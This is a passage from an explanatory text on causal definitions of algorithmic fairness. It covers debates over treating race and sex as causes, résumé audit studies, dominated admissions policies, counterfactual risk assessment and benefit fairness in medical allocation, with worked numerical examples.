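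Even a possible manipulation of race or sex can be the wrong one to consider. The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi imagined altering a fetus's genes to change the future child's race, understood biologically. Weinberger replies that a rejected job applicant is not asking whether she would have got the job if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race, since in that life she would probably never have applied. The basic form of counterfactual fairness uses a similar comparison, because it lets everything downstream of race change.

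### Studying perceived race

In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed a way to study discrimination without breaking Holland's rule. The unit is the decision-maker, and the treatment is the race that the decision-maker perceives. In a résumé study, u is a recruiter, Y₁(u) is the recruiter's response to a résumé with a Black-sounding name, and Y₀(u) is the response to the same résumé with a white-sounding name. The recruiter is the same person in both cases. The approach also solves the timing problem, because the applicant's education and experience came before the recruiter read the name. Researchers can therefore hold them constant without removing part of the effect.

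A résumé study does not, however, measure how race affected the applicant's earlier life. Suppose employers call back 30 percent of experienced applicants and 10 percent of inexperienced ones, and a Black-sounding name lowers each rate by 3 percentage points. Sixty percent of white applicants are experienced, compared with 40 percent of Black applicants, partly because earlier employers turned Black applicants away. Overall, 22 percent of white applicants and 15 percent of Black applicants get a call. A résumé study detects the 3 points that come from the name but not the 4 that come from the difference in experience.

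Greiner and Rubin acknowledged that their approach depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". That seems fair to a recruiter who had no part in those events, but it would be much too generous to Duke Power, which had itself kept Black workers out of its better departments.

Researchers also have to decide when perception begins. In a case that Kohler-Hausmann discusses, the US Justice Department accused the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, of discriminating against Latino drivers. The department's expert used 20,059 records of traffic stops to estimate how being Latino affected the chance of a warning, a citation or an arrest. The judge objected that the analysis left out factors such as how drivers behaved towards the police. But drivers react after an officer has seen them, and an officer who treats Latino drivers more harshly may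 provoke worse reactions. Controlling for the reaction could therefore hide the discrimination.

Weinberger points out that perceived race cannot simply replace race in a causal graph. In a graph with the routes race → hiring and race → qualifications → hiring, the hiring employer's perception could account for the direct route, but it does not explain why the applicant has those qualifications. An auditor who wants to split a hiring gap into direct and indirect effects still needs a variable for race itself.

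### Causes and constituents

Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology, thinks the debate over manipulation misses the main problem. The objection starts from **social constructivism**, the view that racial categories are products of history and social practice rather than natural biological divisions. In Kohler-Hausmann's version, a person's race consists partly of the social position and meanings attached to it.

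Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to causal graphs. They distinguish causes from constituents, the things that make something what it is. Throwing a rock can cause a window to break because the throw and the break are separate events. August is part of what summer means in the northern hemisphere, so it does not cause summer. Similarly, belief in the resurrection is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so it would be odd to treat that belief as a separate effect of Catholicism and control for it.

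Their main example is Berkeley. The argument runs as follows:

1. The usual graph treats sex → department and sex → admission as separate mechanisms, so an analyst can change one and leave the other as it was. This property is called **modularity**. The natural direct effect needs it, because it combines men's choice of departments with the committees' treatment of women.
2. The variable "sex" must therefore keep its meaning whatever happens to department choice.
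3. But the social meaning of being a woman included the expectation that women were less suited to mathematics. The pattern of applications is part of that meaning.
4. If women applied to mathematics as often as men, being a woman would mean something different, and committees might respond to it differently.
5. The calculation therefore changes part of what sex is while assuming that committees respond to sex exactly as before.

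Calculating the natural direct effect as 7.1 points in women's favour requires assuming that department 1 would have treated about 560 female applicants as it treated the 108 who actually applied. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see no reason to expect that.

One possible reply is to ask how a committee would have judged one man's file if it had belonged to a woman, with thousands of other applications unchanged. The pattern that gives sex its social meaning would remain. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that changing one person's circumstances does not separate the categories, just as one Catholic who skips Mass does not make Mass any less Catholic. This is true, but a complaint against a committee concerns how it treated particular people in the society that exists. The objection is much stronger against predictions about a reformed society, including VanderWeele and Robinson's question about health.

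Another of their arguments, which is harder to answer, concerns an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The graph contains the arrow earlobes → admission, which has the same form as sex → admission. Rejecting people for their earlobes is unkind and irrational, but it isn't wrong in the particular way sex discrimination is, because earlobes don't affect people's schooling, careers or standing. Sex does, and the indirect arrows in the graph represent some of those effects. Much of the moral importance of the direct effect of sex therefore comes from indirect arrows, which an auditor sets aside when measuring the direct effect.

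Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to draw constitutive diagrams, which show the social facts that make up a category. They give no procedure for using such a diagram to decide whether a particular employer discriminated.

Kohler-Hausmann extends the objection to perceived race, arguing that recruiters do not see a neutral applicant and then add a race. We cannot change only the perceived race, just as we could not turn Germany into Uruguay while keeping its history, language and institutions. A recruiter may view the same job or university differently when it appears beside a different name. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived* accepts that researchers can still use experiments to test for discrimination, provided that they state and defend a theory of what race is and a standard of fair treatment.

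### Changing the signal

Weinberger replies using one of Kohler-Hausmann's own examples. In an imaginary society, Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. Kohler-Hausmann argues that an anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would miss the social hierarchy. Weinberger agrees, but says that giving a Non-Royal a cape and stick is still a good test of whether people on that pavement treat Royals differently.

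In this test, the cape signals a social category. The researcher sets the signal to the value it would normally have if the person belonged to the other category. Names on résumés work the same way, so researchers must choose names that recruiters will associate with race. Bertrand and Mullainathan surveyed people before their experiment and dropped Maurice and Jerome because respondents did not associate them with Black people, even though both names were disproportionately common among Black Americans.

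Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Society decides how much authenticity is worth, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original. But we can label an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. By changing the label, we learn about the effect of authenticity, although authenticity is more than a label. A category can therefore be socially constructed without consisting of the signals that people use to recognise it.

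Researchers can sometimes block a signal of race instead of changing it. Grogger and Ridgeway (2006) compared the racial make-up of traffic stops by day and by night. If officers cannot see drivers' race in the dark, a larger disparity in daylight suggests that race influences whom they stop.

The method fails when there is no clear limit to the signals. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, copying the candidates' words and gestures. Many spectators disliked the male Clinton more than the original, partly because he smiled so much. But people read a man's smile differently from a woman's, so this reaction does not rule out sexism against Clinton. If the actor smiled less, the academics would have to reconsider every other gesture too. Weinberger concludes that such cases may have no clear causal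 answer, whereas a study that changes only a name usually does.

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues object that this reply works only if names, schools and social position are all signals of race rather than parts of it. This assumption rejects the version of constructivism behind the original objection. They propose two connected causal models instead of one.

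Their analogy is a bird trained to peck at anything red. No one can change an object from red to blue while leaving it crimson, so colour and shade do not belong in one graph as separate causes. But they can appear in separate graphs, and if all shades of red have the same effect, the colour graph accurately summarises the shade graph. In the same way, one model can contain names, ancestry, schools and neighbourhoods, and another can contain race, which summarises them. Modularity then has to hold only within each model.

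This solution makes part of the dispute testable. If race has a single effect, changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé should have about the same effect as changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university. If one change lowers the callback rate by 3 percentage points and the other by 10, race has no single effect, and researchers have to justify how they combine the two. Mossé and colleagues leave open whether race would pass such tests across many settings.

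Mossé and colleagues also separate two questions that critics and defenders of causal models often confuse. Suppose a child is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones*. She could watch it if she were an adult, or if society had different rules about childhood. Résumé studies examine the effect of changing a person's category, while Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are more interested in the effect of changing what the category involves. Mossé and colleagues treat both as causal questions and do not choose between them.

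### Which category, and which counterfactual world?

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) ask modellers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and which facts they hold constant and why. One example they use is "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission."

In a hypothetical example of why the details matter, a university admits people who score at least 70, and Nora scores 66. The application reader deducted 3 points because of her Spanish surname, and poorly funded schools lowered her score by another 5.

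| What is different | Nora's score | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|
| The ethnicity recorded in her file, which the reader ignores | 66 | no |
| The reader believes she is white | 69 | no |
| She grows up in a white family and attends better-funded schools | 74 | yes |

The sentence is false in the first two worlds and true in the last. An auditor who reports only that "race made no difference" could be describing either of the first two.

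Kasirzadeh and Smart suggest that counterfactual fairness may be compatible only with a biological view of race. That is too strong, since Weinberger, as well as Mossé and colleagues, combine counterfactuals with the view that race is socially constructed. Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe counterfactual fairness as keeping a person's other features the same, but Kusner and colleagues' definition lets features that depend on race, such as grades and test scores, change with it. They challenge that definition better when they ask how a modeller knows which features depend on race.

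The fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan takes an intermediate position. A cause need not be manipulable, but the variable needs a stable enough meaning for the claim in question, and we need some knowledge of how it interacts with other variables. "Grass" has a stable enough meaning in "Rain made the grass wet" because botanists' disagreements about what counts as grass do not affect the claim. Describing an experiment is one way to make a variable's meaning clear, but not the only way.

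Social categories can fail this test because societies change, and because people change their behaviour in response to how others classify them. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this response a "looping effect". Race can also depend on the outcomes it supposedly causes. Kohler-Hausmann cites a 2012 study by Saperstein and Penner, who found that Americans' perceptions of a person's race changed over time, and that successful people were more likely to come to be seen as white. Most fairness models have no arrow from success to race. This omission probably doesn't matter in a model of one hiring decision, but it may matter in a model of a whole career.

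### Which methods the objections affect

| Method | Holland's rule | The constructivist objection |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Not affected, because they make no causal claim | Calculation unaffected, but the choice of groups needs a defence |
| Résumé studies, tests for proxy discrimination, and edits to a program's inputs | Not affected, because researchers can change a name or an entry | The measured effect stands, but it may not be the effect of race |
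| Direct and path-specific effects of race or sex | Ruled out | Strongly affected, because they change the category while holding some of its possible constituents fixed |
| Counterfactual fairness | Ruled out | Affected mainly through the background factors |
| Bynum and colleagues' backtracking method | Not affected, because group membership stays the same | Affected if the background factors are part of the category |

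Counterfactual fairness avoids part of the constructivist objection because it changes everything downstream of race together. But it still assumes that something about the person would stay the same, such as a student's "knowledge" in Kusner and colleagues' law school model. Kohler-Hausmann writes that living as a Black man in the United States shaped every aspect of Murphy's person, which suggests that few, if any, traits are unaffected by race. A law school that accepts this point could still use the model's predictions to reduce differences between groups, but it could not present those predictions as the grades each student would have earned as a member of another race.

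## Do causal fairness rules lead to better decisions?

Even if we knew exactly what it means for race to affect a decision, a rule that removes that effect could leave people worse off, including those it was meant to protect. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues argue in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) that most causal fairness rules have this problem. Their main example is a college with fewer places than applicants. Everyone on its admissions committee wants students who will graduate and more students from an underrepresented group, but they disagree about how much each goal matters.

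### The admissions model

The causal graph has these routes:

- race → educational opportunities → preparation → graduation
- opportunities and preparation → test score → admission → graduation
- race → admission

The college sees only race and test score. A committee member values admitting someone from the underrepresented group at

P(Y(1) = 1 | race, test score) + λ

and leaves out λ for everyone else. Y(1) = 1 means that the applicant would graduate if admitted. The number λ, which is at least 0, is the weight this member puts on diversity.

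The researchers simulated 100,000 applicants, a third of them from the underrepresented group, and gave the college places for half. Their equations imply that about 50 percent of that group would graduate if admitted, compared with about 68 percent of the others. They then tested five rules. Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness limit the effect of race on admission. The other three compare groups by what would happen to applicants if the college admitted or rejected them:

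- **Counterfactual equalized odds** requires equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and equal rates among those who would not.
- **Principal fairness** requires equal admission rates among applicants who have the same pair of outcomes, one if admitted and one if rejected.
- **Counterfactual predictive parity** requires that the same share of each group's rejected applicants would have graduated if admitted.

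For each of the five rules, the researchers computed the best policy that satisfied it, with λ set to ¼. In every case, another policy with the same number of places produced more graduates and admitted more applicants from the underrepresented group. In a later revision of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018), they got the same result with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them.

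### Dominated policies

One policy **strongly dominates** another if the college has enough places for it and every committee member prefers it, whatever their λ. Suppose 300 people apply for 150 places. Group 0 has 110 high scorers and 90 low scorers, and group 1, which is underrepresented, has 40 high scorers and 60 low scorers. If admitted, 80 percent of high scorers and 40 percent of low scorers would graduate.

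| Policy | Admitted from group 1 | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 50 | 90 |
| All high scorers | 40 | 120 |
| 90 high scorers from group 0; 40 high and 20 low scorers from group 1 | 60 | 112 |

The third policy strongly dominates the lottery, so no member ranks the lottery first. Members whose λ is below 0.4 prefer the second policy, and those whose λ is above 0.4 prefer the third.

Counterfactual fairness can nevertheless force the college to use the lottery. Suppose any applicant might have had either a high or a low score as a member of the other group. The argument then has three steps:

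1. Take the applicants with the best chance of admission, say high scorers in group 0. The rule requires their chance to equal the average chance they would have had in group 1, where some would have scored high and others low.
2. An average can equal the highest chance only if everyone included in it has that chance. High and low scorers in group 1 must therefore both have it.
3. Low scorers in group 0 must also match an average over group 1, where everybody now has the same chance. So all applicants have the same chance of admission.

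In the simulation, this happened under both counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

The argument fails if we can work out each person's counterfactual score exactly. If belonging to group 1 lowered everybody's score by 5 points, the college could satisfy the rule by setting group 1's cut-off 5 points lower. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare. But effects are uniform in Kusner and colleagues' strongest kind of model, and in the equation X = A + U for the music school's test. A college that applies counterfactual fairness therefore needs either useful information that race does not affect or an untestable assumption about individual scores.

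### What "almost always" means

The general theorem covers counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness and path-specific fairness (which includes counterfactual fairness). For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of these rules is strongly dominated.

Any policy that is not strongly dominated has one cut-off for each group. With two groups, once the college chooses one cut-off, the number of places determines the other. The college can use that one choice to satisfy one fairness condition. Counterfactual equalized odds imposes two, one for future graduates and one for everyone else, so the choice would satisfy both only by coincidence. Demographic parity and counterfactual predictive parity each impose only one condition, so a policy that is not strongly dominated can sometimes satisfy either one.

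As in the causal hierarchy theorem, "almost every" means that the exceptions make up a vanishing share of the possibilities. The result does not measure how much a college loses by following a rule. A policy that led to one fewer graduate in 10,000 and one fewer place for the underrepresented group than an alternative would count as dominated, just like the lottery.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, which is a statistical rule, so the problem does not come from causality. The theorem is therefore no reason for a college to switch from causal rules back to equalized odds.

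### Whose preferences, and which alternatives?

The theorem allows committee members to disagree about diversity, but it makes the strong assumption that they agree on how to rank applicants within each group. In the simulation's equations, admission raises the chance of graduating from 38 to 50 percent for an applicant whose preparation is average for the underrepresented group, but only from 92 to 95 percent for a very well-prepared one. A member who wants the highest graduation rate prefers the well-prepared applicant, while one who wants to help more people get degrees might prefer the average one. The theorem would apply to a committee that agreed on either goal, but not to one split between them.

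The policy that dominates the lottery in the example admits 20 low scorers from group 1 while turning away 20 high scorers from group 0. If the groups are racial, a US college can no longer use this policy, because the Supreme Court barred explicit consideration of race in admissions in 2023. No policy in the example that ignores group membership dominates the lottery, because replacing low scorers with high scorers adds graduates but reduces the number admitted from group 1.

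A more basic reply is that fairness may limit how institutions treat people, whatever the results. The Supreme Court took roughly this view of the pension fund that charged women more, even though the fund's statistics were accurate. Someone who holds this view will not abandon it because a forbidden policy produces more graduates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that someone might favour this procedural view on principle, or because it builds trust, but object that the ethical basis for the mathematical rules is often unclear. It is hard to see what principle would require a college to ignore preparation altogether, so the procedural reply supports a ban on direct discrimination better than it supports counterfactual fairness.

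A fairness rule can also leave both groups worse off. Corbett-Davies and colleagues discuss diabetes screening, which doctors recommend for people whose risk is at least 1.5 percent. At that threshold, doctors would screen 81 percent of Asian Americans and 69 percent of white Americans. To screen 75 percent of both groups, they would have to raise the threshold to 2.2 percent for Asian patients and lower it to 1 percent for white patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a test they need, and some white patients would get one they don't need. Leaving race out of the risk model has a similar effect, because the model then underestimates Asian patients' risk and overestimates white patients' risk.

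Some published responses keep the causal approach but change its aim. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) accepts that causal fairness almost always reduces utility and provides a way to analyse the loss. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) reuses the admissions model and proposes a measure based on how decisions affect people's lives. A range of undominated policies can satisfy this measure perfectly. The measure is probably the better answer to the theorem, because it lets a college choose between graduation and diversity without giving up some of both.

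### Predicting risk or reducing it

Nilforoshan and colleagues also want to keep causal reasoning, but they would use it to predict the results of a decision instead of to remove the influence of race. Barabas and colleagues had made a related case for criminal justice in *Interventions over Predictions* (2017). They argue that the central ethical question about risk assessment is what it is for, not just whether it is biased or accurate. A court that only predicts who will reoffend cannot break a cycle that punishment contributes to. They would use machine learning to look for possible causes of crime, test these in causal models and choose interventions that reduce the risk. For example, if a defendant is likely to miss a hearing for lack of transport, a lift to the courthouse may do more good than detention.

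Predictions can also mislead because past decisions affected the outcomes in the records. Suppose a school has one tutoring place and two candidates:

| | Student 1 | Student 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing without a tutor | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of failing with a tutor | 75% | 20% |
| Similar students who had a tutor in the past | 10% | 90% |
| Failure rate of similar students in the records | 79.5% | 23% |
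| Benefit of a tutor | 5 points | 30 points |

An ordinary risk score predicts the failure rate in the records. It makes Student 2 look safe because the school used to tutor nearly everyone like Student 2. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) proposes instead predicting the outcome under a specified decision, such as not providing a tutor. This raises Student 2's score from 23 to 50 percent. Both scores still rank Student 1 first, but a ranking by benefit puts Student 2 first.

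The school can estimate a student's risk without a tutor by looking at similar students who did not have one. This can fail if unrecorded factors influenced who got a tutor, as with approved and refused loan applicants. The school could also offer tutoring by lottery and compare the results, so Holland's objection to treating race as a cause does not apply to tutoring.

Coston and colleagues tested the method on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which cases to investigate. An ordinary model predicted whether someone would report the family again within six months, regardless of what the workers had decided. A second model predicted whether this would happen without an investigation. Investigating the half of cases that the second model scored highest would cover 73 percent of those in which social workers later removed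 a child from home. Using the ordinary model's scores would cover only about 50 percent, no better than choosing at random.

The comparison assumes that social workers removed the children who were most at risk. The researchers mention evidence that black families are disproportionately involved with child welfare services, so the removals may be biased too. Even so, the ordinary model gave higher risk scores to cases that workers had declined to investigate than to those they had acted on, which suggests that it scored cases as low risk because the workers' help had succeeded.

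### Fairness tests that allow for help

The same mistake can distort error rates. In one of Coston and colleagues' examples, tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone with a tutor passes. Suppose a class has 20 boys and 20 girls, and 8 of each would fail without a tutor. A program correctly flags all 16, and the 8 boys get tutors. All 20 boys then pass, so the 8 who were flagged count as false positives, a rate of 40 percent. The rate for girls is zero because all 8 flagged girls fail. An auditor using these records would wrongly conclude that the program is biased against boys, when the unfairness comes from a timetable that keeps girls out of tutoring.

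Coston and colleagues therefore define error rates by what would have happened without help. They prove that a program with equal error rates in the records can have unequal rates by this definition, except under conditions they consider unlikely in practice.

They also reject counterfactuals about the protected attribute for these decisions. Suppose a girl is likely to fail because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. If the school used the risk she would have had as a boy, it might refuse her the tutor she needs. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) similarly argues that a child in danger of neglect needs protection, whatever the danger would have been if the child were of another race. This objection seems right for decisions about help, but it is weaker for decisions such as hiring, where an applicant may be asking the employer to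 disregard a disadvantage.

Decisions often involve more than a yes or no. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) therefore measures differences in loan terms as well as in approvals. It also measures the extent to which worse terms, such as the higher interest rates that one group paid in the bank example, lead to more defaults.

### Those who need help and those who gain from it

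Student 1 is more likely to fail, but Student 2 would gain more from a tutor. Many public programmes rely on the assumption that the people at highest risk also benefit most. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes research on a programme for unemployed people in which predicted time out of work was generally unrelated to how much the programme helped, so more accurate predictions would not have identified who would benefit most. But there can be strong moral reasons to help those in greatest need even if others would gain more.

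*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) examines this choice for ventilators. Suppose 100 patients need a ventilator. Without one, 50 of them have a 20 percent chance of survival and the other 50 have a 40 percent chance. A ventilator doubles each patient's chance, so the healthier patients gain more.

| | Expected survivors | Lowest chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ventilators, healthier patients first | 46 | 20% |
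| 40 ventilators, sicker patients first | 38 | 20% |
| 95 ventilators, healthier patients first | 59 | 20% |
| 95 ventilators, sicker patients first | 58 | 40% |

With 40 ventilators, putting sicker patients first saves eight fewer lives and still leaves some of those patients with a 20 percent chance. With 95, it saves one fewer life and doubles the lowest chance. A hospital could therefore reasonably put healthier patients first in a crisis and sicker patients first in normal times, without changing its values.

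Prioritizing the worst outcomes can also change how groups fare. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) considers a planner with a limited budget who gives up some average welfare to improve the worst outcomes. This shifts treatment towards Black individuals, even though the planner's goal includes no fairness rule and gives no group extra weight. The shift depends on who is worst off in the data, so it would not protect a group whose members face discrimination but are otherwise well off.

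### Equal treatment at equal benefit

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, start from a modest requirement, **benefit fairness**. People who would benefit equally from a treatment should have the same chance of getting it, whatever their group. The benefit is the difference a treatment makes to the chance of a good outcome among people with the same recorded features:

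benefit = P(Y(1) = 1 | features) − P(Y(0) = 1 | features)

Here Y(1) is the outcome with treatment and Y(0) is the outcome without it. A hospital saves the most lives by treating the patients with the largest benefit until it runs out of capacity. It can also satisfy benefit fairness, without saving fewer lives, by treating patients with equal benefit alike in both groups.

Principal fairness, which may seem more natural, would give the same chance of treatment to everyone the treatment would save. But no one can identify these people, even from an experiment. If 50 percent of patients survive without surgery and 60 percent survive with it, the 10-point gain could mean that surgery saves 10 percent and harms nobody, or that it saves 50 percent and kills 40 percent.

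Benefit fairness can still leave a large gap between groups. In Plečko and Bareinboim's invented example, surgery helps cancer patients more the sicker they are. Men are sicker on average because women have regular screening and get an earlier diagnosis. The hospital can operate on half of all patients, who include equal numbers of men and women. The equations give these results, compared with no surgery:

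| Policy | Men treated | Women treated | Extra survivors per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat those who benefit most | 75% | 25% | 125 |
| Limit the gap to 20 points | 60% | 40% | 122 |
| Remove the effect of earlier diagnosis | 50% | 50% | 116 |

The last policy estimates how sick each woman would have been if her illness had progressed as far as a man's, and then treats the patients with the largest counterfactual benefit. Under this policy, nine more patients per 1,000 die. It is also hard to justify, because it gives a woman surgery ahead of a sicker man on the grounds that she would have been sicker without screening. Coston and colleagues' objection to imagining a different sex also applies here.

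Limiting the gap is easier to defend. The hospital treats the patients who benefit most within each sex, using separate cut-offs for men and women. Nilforoshan and colleagues showed that every undominated policy has this form. Causal analysis can help decide how large a gap is acceptable, and the hospital then saves as many lives as it can within that limit. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that this method can treat the same people as the counterfactual one if correcting the benefits would not change how patients rank within either sex.

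They also studied 50,827 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. Doctors put 10.6 percent of them on ventilators within two days. Men were about 2.2 percentage points more likely than women to get one, and 1.6 points of this was a direct effect of sex. Allocating the same number of ventilators by estimated benefit cut the gap to about 0.9 points. But "benefit" meant better oxygen levels over three hours, not survival, and doctors may have had reasons for their choices that the records omit. The study is therefore a reason to investigate how the hospital allocates ventilators, but not enough evidence to let a program allocate them.

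Equal treatment and equal results can also conflict. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) proves that at most one policy can be fair in both its actions and its outcomes, and often there may be none. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) points out that a policy for repeated decisions can satisfy benefit fairness at every step and still lead to unequal results, because earlier decisions put the groups in different situations.

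Finally, one group may benefit less than another because the help on offer does not suit it. In another of Coston and colleagues' examples, a school hires a tutor who is effective only with boys. Benefit fairness would allow the school to give every tutoring place to a boy, since no girl would benefit. The school would do better to hire a different tutor, but it cannot learn how much girls would gain from that tutor's help by estimating who benefits from the current one.
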